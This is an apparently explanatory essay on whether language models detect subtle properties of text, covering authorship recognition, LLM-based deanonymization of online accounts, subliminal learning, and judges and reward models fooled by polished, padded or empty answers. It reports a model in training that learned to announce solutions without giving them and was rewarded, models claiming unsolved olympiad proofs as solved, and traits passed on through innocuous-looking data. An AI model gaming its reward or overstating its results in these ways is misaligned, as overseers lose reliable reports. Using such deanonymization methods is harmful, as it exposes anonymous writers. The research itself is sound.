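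Such scores can change quickly between generations of models. In the same experiment, Qwen3-32B, from the previous generation of the same family, got 10.5% of the grids right, and the smaller Qwen3-8B got 4.0%. The newer Qwen3.5-9B got 32.9%, about three times as many as Qwen3-32B, with less than a third of the parameters. None of the models could have seen these particular puzzles, but the newer ones may have been trained on more puzzles of this kind, so the improvement could be partly specific to coloured grids.

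## Can models detect what a reader does not notice?

Some critics think that models pick up only what a skimming reader would notice. Authorship is a good test of this claim because most readers can't name the author of an unsigned paragraph, however long they look at it. If models can identify the author, they aren't limited to what is noticeable at a glance, even if the cues they use are simple.

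### A draft about political television

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave 125 words of an unpublished draft to Claude Opus 4.7, a new model from Anthropic, and asked it to guess the author. The draft was about the appeal of other countries' political television, in this case the Ukrainian series *Servant of the People*. Claude answered that the most likely author was Kelsey Piper.

Piper points out in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that the start of a political column already narrows down the possible authors, so she tried other kinds of writing, including some she had never published.

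| Text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column on political television | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| Progress report on a pupil's writing | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Part of a fantasy novel (about 500 words) | Piper | K.J. Parker | Not reported |
| College application essay from 15 years earlier | Piper | Piper | Not reported |

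A week earlier, the previous version of Claude had insisted that the film review was by someone else.

As a precaution, Piper used incognito mode with the memory feature off, and her account contained no information about her. A friend got the same result on his own computer, and Piper also got it when she used the programming interface instead of the chat website. Her prompt for the film review also told Claude not to search the web.

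The method failed on Piper's friends who publish little under their own names. When she pasted in messages that one friend had written in a private chat group, Claude guessed two other members of the group, including Piper herself. She thinks people pick up habits of style from their friends. A reader of the article suggested that Claude had learned from its training data that Piper likes to play this guessing game, and so tried her name first. That could explain why it named her as the author of a friend's messages, but not why it also recognises people who aren't known for the game.

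Claude and ChatGPT gave poor explanations for their correct guesses. Claude claimed that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, famously love the film in the review. Piper doubts that they do. ChatGPT claimed that the college essay was clearly by someone who would later explain complex policy ideas. Piper thinks the models make up these reasons after guessing. If so, a model can identify a text's author without being able to report which cues it used.

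### Other people's attempts

Patrick Stevens, who describes himself as a very minor internet personality, reports a similar test in *Claude knows who you are*. He gave Claude two paragraphs about a move in Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject he had published almost nothing about, and it named him. This worked in about 90% of his attempts on the first day but only about 15% on the next, and he couldn't explain the difference.

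His prompt also contained clues. In it, he told Claude that it had already recognised the author from his published work, which limits the candidates to people whose writing Claude knows, and the text was recognisably British. Stevens never got Claude to name him from the introduction alone, so the jiu-jitsu paragraphs must have helped. Other people who tried the same prompt sometimes got different names from the same circle of bloggers, including Sarah Constantin, whose essay on GPT-2 appeared earlier.

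Another blogger, who has written a great deal under his own name, gave Claude Opus 4.7, ChatGPT and Gemini three of his short unpublished texts, including an email. All three models named him every time, so the ability isn't specific to Claude. He then gave them four drafts of his college application essays from 2003, between 332 and 602 words long, and none of the models recognised him in any of them. The drafts were longer than Piper's column, so length can't have been the problem. He thinks his style has changed more than Piper's. It's also possible that his current subjects had helped the models and that the essays lacked them.

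Claude may sometimes recognise a community and then name its best-known member. A Finnish blogger found that Claude could identify him, but another Finn in the same community said Claude kept attributing his own writing to that blogger. Account settings can also reveal the answer. Claude first gave one reader of Piper's article the names of writers listed in that reader's account preferences, and named Piper only after the reader deleted the list. Another user found that the hidden instructions in an incognito chat included the city he was in.

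People who get a startling result are also more likely to write about it. The *'truesight (stylometry)' directory* on Gwern's website lists several more reports from 2026, with titles about Claude's ability to recognise particular people. We can't learn from such a list how often Claude fails. But selective reporting is a poor explanation for Piper's results, because a model guessing at random among well-known writers would almost never name the same correct person for five different texts. We can be fairly confident that the ability exists, but we don't know how many writers it works on.

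### Separating style, topic and memory

A model may guess an author correctly because the text names the author's employer, because it is about the author's favourite subject, or because the model has memorised it. Only correct guesses that these explanations don't account for show that the model can recognise a style. Stylometry, the inference of authorship or author traits from measurable habits of writing, has always had this problem.

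The essay *Truesight*, named after a nickname for this ability, proposes a set of tests called TruesightBench. In one, the model chooses a writer's native language, region, education or profession from a fixed list. In another, it chooses the author of a passage from a set of candidates. Fixed options matter because developers may have trained a model not to speculate about people, and a refusal doesn't show what the model could infer. If the model's probabilities are available, the tester can compare the probability of each option without asking for an answer in words. The tester then changes the passages and repeats the tests.

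| Change | What it mostly removes | What it suggests if accuracy holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Mask names, places and organisations | Direct clues to who and where the author is | The model didn't need those clues |
| Paraphrase the text | Wording, punctuation and rhythm | The author's topics and ideas are enough |
| Shuffle the sentences | The order of the points | The cues lie within single sentences |
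| Use private authors, whose work is not in the training data | Memory of the author's writing | The model can infer authorship from the passages in front of it |

Suppose a model has to choose each passage's author from 20 candidates, where guessing would be right 5% of the time, and it is right on 60% of the original passages. If accuracy is 56% with masked names, 58% with shuffled sentences and 12% after paraphrasing, the model was probably relying on style within sentences. If accuracy is still 55% after paraphrasing, topic is a better explanation. With private authors, the tester would have to supply samples of each candidate's writing, since the model can't know their names. If accuracy then fell sharply, the earlier success probably depended on memory.

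All of these changes are imperfect. Masking "Kyiv" doesn't hide that a text is about Ukraine, and a paraphrase may keep the writer's way of building an argument while adding the paraphrasing model's own habits. The proposal therefore also calls for comparisons with people and with older stylometric methods. When the proposal appeared, its author had done none of the work and didn't expect to start for at least a year.

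Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, had already applied some of these controls to novels. They trained models to name the author of single sentences of 20 to 50 words from 81 novels by 27 authors, written between 1839 and 1937. The two best models, Llama-3 8B and Flan-T5 XL, were right more than half of the time, compared with 3.7% for guessing.

Memory mattered a great deal for Llama-3 and hardly at all for Flan-T5, a difference that the final scores do not show. Before any training on the task, Llama-3 could name the author of 33% of the sentences, including 88% of those by Dickens. Flan-T5 could do this for only one sentence in the test set, so it must have learned from the training examples how to tell the authors apart.

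Hicke and Mimno also kept one novel by each author out of training. Accuracy was lower on these novels, at roughly 24%, but still about six and a half times the chance rate. The models had therefore learned some habits of the authors as well as features of particular books. Masking proper nouns in the unseen novels lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points for Llama-3 and 4 for Flan-T5. Shuffling the words within each sentence lowered it much more, and Flan-T5 then did worse than a simple program that uses only which words occur. This suggests that Flan-T5 relies on word order. It doesn't show that word order is necessary for recognising the authors, because the model had trained only on normal sentences.

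### Matching accounts by what people reveal

Models can also infer things about people from the content of their writing. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues studied how models infer personal attributes from online posts. They observed that models don't necessarily exceed human ability, because a skilled investigator would recognise the same signals, but models do the work much more cheaply.

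Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether models can identify people from their posts. For 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, they used a model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts. An AI agent with web search then correctly identified 226 of the users and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

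They also built a system to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model first summarises what each person reveals about themselves. The system converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and finds the 100 accounts most similar to each profile. A language model picks the most likely match, and a stronger model (GPT-5.2) checks the choice and rates its confidence in it. The system can then keep only the matches above a given confidence level.

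Precision is the share of the system's guesses that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches that it found. At 99% precision, the full system reached 45.1% recall, or about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones. Similarity search without the reasoning steps reached 4.4%, and an older method that compares lists of attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages reached 0.1%.

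The system did better with fewer candidates and with more information. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit film fan's posts into two artificial accounts and tried to match the accounts using only opinions about films. They matched 3.1% of the people who mentioned one film in both halves, but 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more.

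These numbers probably overstate the risk to a careful anonymous writer, because someone who links to their LinkedIn profile is making little effort to stay anonymous. The agent was less successful on real anonymised interviews. It apparently identified nine of the 33 scientists who had described their past research, and people had to judge by hand whether the matches were right.

This is weak evidence against "noticeable at a glance", because any reader could notice each of the identifying facts. It is better evidence of depth, because the facts were scattered over many posts and the system had to work out whether they all fitted the same person. The increase from 4.4% to 45.1% suggests that much of the system's success came from this comparison. Recall at 99% precision was also higher with high reasoning effort (45.1%) than with low (36.0%).

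### Which model wrote this?

Experiments on text written by language models avoid some of the problems with human authors. A researcher can collect as many answers as needed and give several models the same prompts, so differences in the prompts can't reveal which model wrote an answer.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a language-model-based classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on the rest. The classifier identified the correct model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then repeated the training and testing on altered versions of the answers.

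| Version of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the words removed | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Most of the information is simple. A basic statistical method that used only the frequencies of single words and pairs of neighbouring words was right 85.5% of the time. Some of the differences were in function words, which readers tend to overlook. For instance, Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other models.

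The translations are harder to explain this way, because a Chinese version contains none of the original English words. The models' answers must also differ in content, such as which points they include and how much detail they give. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models differ in meaning as well as wording. That may be right, but the classifier could still have relied on simple statistics of the Chinese text, since a more detailed answer contains different words in any language.

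The classifier was much less successful with similar models. It distinguished between four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. When two versions of a text came from the same model with different settings for choosing words at random, it did only slightly better than chance.

The same seems to be true of simpler classifiers. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, found that short sequences of characters, words and parts of speech separate human text from the output of several models almost as well as neural networks do. A detector trained on one model's writing recognised other models from the same family nearly as often, but the share it caught fell by 62 percentage points with models from other families. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synergizing Stylometrics with Semantics*, built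 a more complicated system that adds grammatical features to the output of a neural network. It scores 95.6% (on a measure that combines precision and recall) at telling apart people and six families of models.

All five models that Sun and colleagues compared are now out of date. Freeburg's counts of em dashes suggest that newer models still have distinctive habits, but if developers change those habits, a classifier would have to learn new ones. The results show that a trained classifier can use cues that an ordinary reader misses. People might also be able to learn these cues, but we don't know how well they could do the task after studying 50,000 labelled answers.

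### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a stranger case, which they called subliminal learning. For example, they told a model (the teacher) that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a copy of the model without this instruction (the student) on those numbers. This made the student much more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal. The teacher can produce code or reasoning instead of numbers, and the trait it passes on can be a tendency towards harmful behaviour, as *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains.

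No reader would notice a preference for cats in a list like "412, 533, 654". The researchers also filter the data before training, and in the number experiments they discard everything except numbers and separators. Yet the lists must differ slightly from those of a teacher without the preference, or the student would have nothing to learn.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) investigates when this happens. LoRA is a way of training a model further with fewer computing resources. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small correction to each large table of numbers in the model. LoRA builds each correction from two narrow tables, whose width, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which has a million entries, the two narrow tables at rank 8 have 16,000 entries in total.

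The effect depended strongly on the LoRA rank. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about its favourite animal. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, the figure was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared. A preference for dolphins never transferred, and Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect at all.

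The text around the questions mattered just as much. Each training example begins with a short standard instruction, such as one telling the model that it is Qwen and a helpful assistant. A rank 8 student trained with an instruction that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when tested with the Qwen instruction. Nief and colleagues could also remove most of the effect by switching off the LoRA correction at the word "Qwen" alone. Apparently the student had learned to imitate the teacher's numbers by shifting its internal state whenever it met the name it was trained with, and that shift also produced the preference.

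The title of Cloud and colleagues' paper claims slightly more than their evidence supports. They found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't say what training method the service uses, and it has since closed the service for the GPT-4 models, so other researchers can't repeat those experiments.

The signal also seems to be concentrated in a few places. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that the best way to weaken the effect is usually to find the tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written something different. This requires access to such teachers, so the method is of little use against an attacker whose aim is unknown.

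Subliminal learning is clear evidence that training can pass on information that no human reader would notice. But the experiment did not test whether the student could look at a list and tell that its author liked cats. The student changed in response to thousands of examples, which is not quite the same as identifying a property of the text. The information may also be only a slight preference for some digits over others at certain points, which would make it a shallow property that people can't see.

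### Many weak cues

Suppose that each word in a text carries 0.05 bits of information about its author. This is roughly what you would get if each word were 3.5% more likely to come from that author than from the other candidates, since 2^0.05 ≈ 1.035. Nobody would notice such a small difference. But if we treat the words as independent, we can add up the information:

150 × 0.05 = 7.5 bits, and 2^7.5 ≈ 181.

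So 150 words would be enough to single out one of about 180 candidates. Picking one writer out of a million takes about 20 bits, or 400 words at the same rate. But if the subject of the text and a few British spellings have already narrowed the million to 180, 150 words are enough. A model could appear to have remarkable insight into a writer just by adding up many simple cues.

Words are not independent. Someone who writes "closed guard" in a text about jiu-jitsu will probably also write "sweep", so the second term adds little information about who they are. Adding up the information from each word therefore overestimates how much a real text carries.

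The novels provide a rough check on the rate of 0.05 bits. To identify which of 27 equally common authors wrote a sentence, and be right half of the time, a model must get at least 1.4 bits from each sentence on average, by a standard result in information theory called Fano's inequality. For a 30-word sentence, that is just under 0.05 bits per word. However, some of this accuracy came from memory and from features of particular books. At 24% accuracy, the rate on the unseen novels, the minimum is only about 0.4 bits per sentence, or 0.013 per word. The true amounts may be higher, because a model may not use all the information in a sentence.

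This makes authorship a poor test of depth. Readers find it hard to notice, but a program can often identify it by looking at one or two words at a time and adding up the results, with no steps that depend on earlier ones. Critics who say that models detect only what is noticeable at a glance are therefore wrong. Nearly all of the results on telling models apart are still compatible with the view that models detect only simple statistics. That view has more trouble explaining the matching of accounts, where reasoning about the candidates helped so much, and perhaps Flan-T5's reliance on word order.

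Adding up weak cues works for identifying who wrote a text because nearly every word provides a little evidence. It wouldn't help much with the schoolbook proof that 2 = 1. A model that misses the line that divides by zero can't detect the error from the other lines, because they are all valid algebra.

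## Can models find errors that look right at a glance?

Errors are a better test of depth than authorship, because one wrong line can spoil work in which everything else is right. Researchers can also establish independently whether there is an error, for example by running a program or planting a contradiction in a story. A model that judges by appearance should accept faulty work whenever the writing is good enough.

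### Polished but wrong

Developers often use a language model, called an LLM judge, to assess other models' answers. In pairwise judging, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one, so guessing would be right half the time. A fair test of a judge needs pairs in which one answer is clearly better, but often neither is. In two earlier collections of such pairs, human annotators agreed with each other only 63% and 66% of the time.

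Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. Experts agreed on which was which 94% of the time. For 319 of the pairs, the researchers looked for wrong answers that made a better impression than the right ones. In one method, they gave the real instruction to a weak model and a similar instruction to a stronger one. The stronger model's answer tends to be more polished, but it answers the wrong request.

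GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5% of the ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the misleading ones. ChatGPT did worse than chance on the misleading pairs, partly because Zeng and colleagues had collected eight ChatGPT verdicts on each candidate pair and discarded the pair if most were right. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that models trained specially for judging also fell below chance on LLMBar's misleading pairs, and the selection method is less likely to explain that result.

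Reward models, whose scores developers use to train other models, can make the same mistake, and the model in training then learns from it. A reward model scores one answer at a time. In the usual training formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), where *r*A and *r*B are their scores.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scored three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" instead of "superposition" is wrong but scored 4.47. Converted to a preference rate, that gap predicts that people would prefer the correct answer 50.2% of the time, so the reward model barely distinguished the two answers. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66, more than the correct one.

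To measure this more widely, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o produce correct and incorrect answers to the same prompts, then prepared each answer in three styles: short, long, and long with markdown formatting. They tested nearly 40 reward models on every combination. The table shows three of them, including Skywork, which had the highest average.

| Reward model | Right answer is longer or more formatted | Same style | Wrong answer is longer or more formatted |
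|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

On mathematics problems where the wrong answer had the richer style, Skywork was right only 28.4% of the time. SOLAR scored much higher in the last column but badly in the first, so it probably just prefers plain answers. Only a reward model that does well in all three columns can be judging by content. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses RM-Bench this way to test whether a new method removes biases from reward models.

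Judges can even accept replies with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. The model they were training had learned to announce a solution without giving one, and the judge kept rewarding it. The researchers then gave several judges a question, the correct answer and a reply of this kind, and asked whether the reply was correct. On one set of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted such replies 66% of the time on average and GPT-4o 10%, while OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1%.

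Being larger did not make the judges harder to fool. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted 51% of the empty replies, and the 7-billion version accepted 9%. But a judge doesn't need deep analysis to see that an empty reply doesn't match the correct answer, and the problem was easy to fix. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges accepted almost no empty replies, even of kinds that weren't in the new examples.

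### Correcting for style

One way to correct a judge's preference for length is to estimate it from many verdicts and subtract it. The tester fits a formula such as

log-odds that the judge prefers A = *q* + *b* × (length of A − length of B),

where *q* is the part of the preference that length doesn't explain. Suppose a judge prefers one model's answers 70% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.85. If 0.60 of this comes from the extra length of the answers, 0.25 remains, and the corrected preference is 56%.

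This correction goes too far if the extra length makes the answers more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two cases. When one answer was a cut-off version of the other, every judge preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. When the extra length was only padding, three judges, including a Llama model, preferred the padded answer. Claude leaned towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o hardly favoured either. A correction that suits one judge may therefore make another worse.

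Changing the prompt can also help. Telling GPT-4 to first consider whether an answer carries out the instruction raised its score on LLMBar's misleading pairs from 73.1% to 80.8%. Its score reached 82.8% when it also had to write its own criteria and its own answer before comparing the two answers in each pair.

More recent judges have lost some of these biases. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They changed one irrelevant feature at a time, measured the share of verdicts that changed, and subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again. If 12% of verdicts change after an edit and 3% on repetition, the measured bias is 9 percentage points.

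The 2026 judges hardly ever changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, a common fault in older judges. All five still changed verdicts when the researchers padded the better answer, but that isn't necessarily a mistake. Both answers in this test are correct, and the better one is only clearer and more coherent, so padding may remove its advantage.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. These models were more biased than the 2026 LLM judges, possibly because LLM judges write a short explanation before their verdict, though the two groups also differ in other ways. Both answers were again correct, so the drop shows that tone affects the verdict, but not that the models would miss a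 factual error.

### Flawed proofs

A proof is a harder test because every line may look plausible, and the judge has to follow how the lines depend on each other. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had experienced competitors grade the solutions. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the models scored below 5%. People usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed that they had.

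The researchers then asked three models to grade the same solutions. Even with a marking scheme and a correct solution for comparison, two of the three gave marks that were far too high.

| Solutions by | Human graders | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
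| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

o3-mini gave its own solutions nearly 22 times as many points as the human graders did. It gave the highest total to QwQ, perhaps because QwQ's solutions tended to be simple and easy to read. o4-mini's grades were much closer to the human grades, but it gave 41.3% more points to solutions by OpenAI's models in a comparison that adjusted for the human grades.

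Models have since become far better at producing such proofs. There is less evidence of progress in grading them, but *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng et al., October 2026) addresses grading directly. The researchers took correct solutions to the same six problems and planted errors in them, such as using a lemma without justifying it. This produced 48 solutions, each with a known flaw and a target grade. Two experts graded them independently.

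Their measure of agreement, quadratic weighted kappa, is

κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *E*ᵢⱼ), with *w*ᵢⱼ proportional to (*i* − *j*)².

*O*ᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives *i* points and the other gives *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is how often this would happen by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the weights are squares, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. The two experts reached 0.76, and none of the 20 models that Ospanov and colleagues tested agreed with the experts that well.

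However, the experts gave exactly the same grade only 58% of the time, so a model whose grade differs from an expert's by one point may not have missed anything. We also can't conclude much about mathematics in general from only six problems.

Judging whether a proof is right or wrong may be easier than giving it the right number of points. According to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the best cheap open-weight judges do as well as leading models on this task, at 1–10% of the cost. With several verdicts on each proof, the user can choose whether to focus on rejecting flawed proofs or accepting valid ones. Suppose a judge passes 90% of valid proofs and 10% of flawed ones, and its verdicts are independent. If a proof must pass three times out of three, 73% of valid proofs and 0.1% of flawed ones are accepted. If two passes out of three are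 enough, the figures are 97% and 2.8%. In practice, the same model will often miss the same error three times, so voting helps less than this.

The results are less favourable in research mathematics. *LemmaBench* (2026) takes lemmas (small results that help to prove larger ones) from new papers and asks models to prove them. When mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs that a model judge had accepted, they found 17–33% of them to be wrong, depending on which model had written the proof. The judge also rejected proofs for imprecision that wouldn't bother a mathematician.

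A judge could reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason, so some tests also ask where the first error is. The answer isn't always well defined. If a proof by cases leaves out a case, the mistake is an omission rather than a written step. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tells its annotators to mark the step that states the conclusion, because it is the first claim that the earlier steps don't justify. A model that noticed the gap but pointed to a neighbouring line would get no credit for that step, so scores for locating errors can understate what a model detected.

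### Faulty programs

The names and comments in a program are written for people, and they can be wrong. Suppose a function is called "is_even", and a comment above it says it returns "true" for even numbers, but the code returns "true" if dividing the number by two leaves a remainder of one. A reader who trusts the name will approve the code. To find the bug, the reader has to ignore the name and work out what the code does with a number such as 4.

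RM-Bench has a related test that uses misleading style in the reply instead of misleading names in the code. It contains 228 programming tasks, each with one right and one wrong solution, as determined by unit tests. Skywork preferred the right program 54.5% of the time on average, and 30.7% of the time when the wrong one came in a longer or more formatted reply. Nemotron had the best code score among the top 20 reward models, at 59.4%. So these models did poorly on code even when style did not count against the right answer.

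Reward models are at a disadvantage in finding these errors because they score a program without running it or writing out what each line does. A system that can run code would expose the bug in "is_even" by trying one number, however convincing the comment was. Such systems are more useful for finding bugs, but finding a bug by running the code is weaker evidence that the model itself can detect one despite a misleading name.

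### Plot holes

Two statements in a story may seem to conflict but be consistent because of an event between them. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) describes a fairy tale in which a dragon falls asleep for a year, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. A model's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon, who should have been asleep, was chasing the prince.

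Ahuja and colleagues define this kind of plot hole, a continuity error, as a statement in a story that the rest of the story implies is false. In practice, a reader also needs ordinary knowledge that the story doesn't mention, such as that sleeping dragons don't chase anyone.

To make a test called FlawedFictions, researchers used language models to pick a fact from the first act of a story and rewrite the whole story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. People checked each result and accepted about 70%, which left 207 flawed stories. The researchers added 207 original stories, so guessing would be right half the time. For a second test with longer stories, they used 97 flawed and 103 original fairy tales.

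| Model or reader | Shorter stories (731 words on average) | Longer stories (2,703 words on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 73% | 54% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, with chain of thought | 64% | 56% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 45% |
| English students | 76% | Not tested |

The best model equalled the students on shorter stories but was close to guessing on longer ones. Part of the reason may be that longer stories have more possible contradictions. A story of roughly 46 sentences, like the shorter ones, has about 1,000 pairs of sentences to compare, while one of roughly 169, like the longer ones, has about 14,000. Comparing pairs isn't enough, either. A program that did this scored only 53% on the shorter stories, because it would flag a contradiction if a dragon was asleep in one sentence and in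 a chase in another, even if somebody had woken him in between.

More reasoning mostly didn't help. On the shorter stories, o1 scored 71% at low effort and 69% at high effort. Ahuja and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often fixed on one supposed plot hole and kept defending it. Models also wrongly flagged things a person wouldn't, such as a character's bluff or magic in a fairy tale. The students usually erred by overlooking details.

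The comparison with people is rough because only nine students took part and they read a sample of 50 stories. The original stories can also contain plot holes, and a model loses marks for finding one of these.

All these models date from early 2025 or before. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (December 2025) still reported accuracy only slightly above 50% for a model not yet trained on the task. *Lost in Stories* (2026) uses a language model to find inconsistencies in long generated stories. Its results therefore depend on whether that model can do a task that the models of early 2025 did badly even on texts of less than 4,000 words.

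### Work that appearance can't get past

On some tasks, an answer that only looks right gets no credit, because a program or an expert can check it. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, from the research institute Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. A model can't reach that score just by writing well, although FrontierMath checks only final answers and not the reasoning behind them.

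Models apparently helped to find errors in FrontierMath that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had missed. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review then found errors in 42% of all 350 problems, and Epoch AI revised 135 and removed 12. It isn't clear how many of the AI's flags were right.

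On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. On average, a result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

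For many of the results, OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean would reject the schoolbook proof that 2 = 1, however fluently it was explained, because Lean's rule for cancelling (*a* − *b*) requires a proof that *a* − *b* isn't zero.

A proof checker verifies that a formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms, but not that the statement matches the claim in the paper. For example, Lean will accept a proof that 2 = 1 whenever *a* = *b* and *a* ≠ *b*. No *a* and *b* meet both conditions, so the theorem is true but uninformative. A contradiction between conditions, or an unusual definition, might be much harder to spot in a long formal statement. Mathematicians therefore still have to examine the assumptions and decide whether the result matters, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems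 that stumped researchers* points out.

Many of the manuscripts have no such check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) says that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 more. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts. A wrong sign is easy to overlook because the rest of the line looks the same.

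Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Those would help readers judge how reliable the model is, though they would not affect whether any given proof is correct. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

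Some of the writing is also hard to follow. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Some of these papers may be right even though they read badly, nearly the opposite of GPT-2's unicorn story, which read well until someone paid attention.

If even a fraction of the Lean proofs establish what OpenAI claims, they are strong evidence against the fixed-limit view in mathematics. A long proof that passes the checker is valid, which is a deep property, regardless of the process that produced it.

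### Unable to check, or not prompted to?

A model that proves a hard theorem can still misjudge someone else's proof. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that the mathematician Melissa Lee asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of OpenAI's more famous claims. ChatGPT called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Such caution may have been sensible for an extraordinary claim, but it doesn't show that the model had found a mistake.

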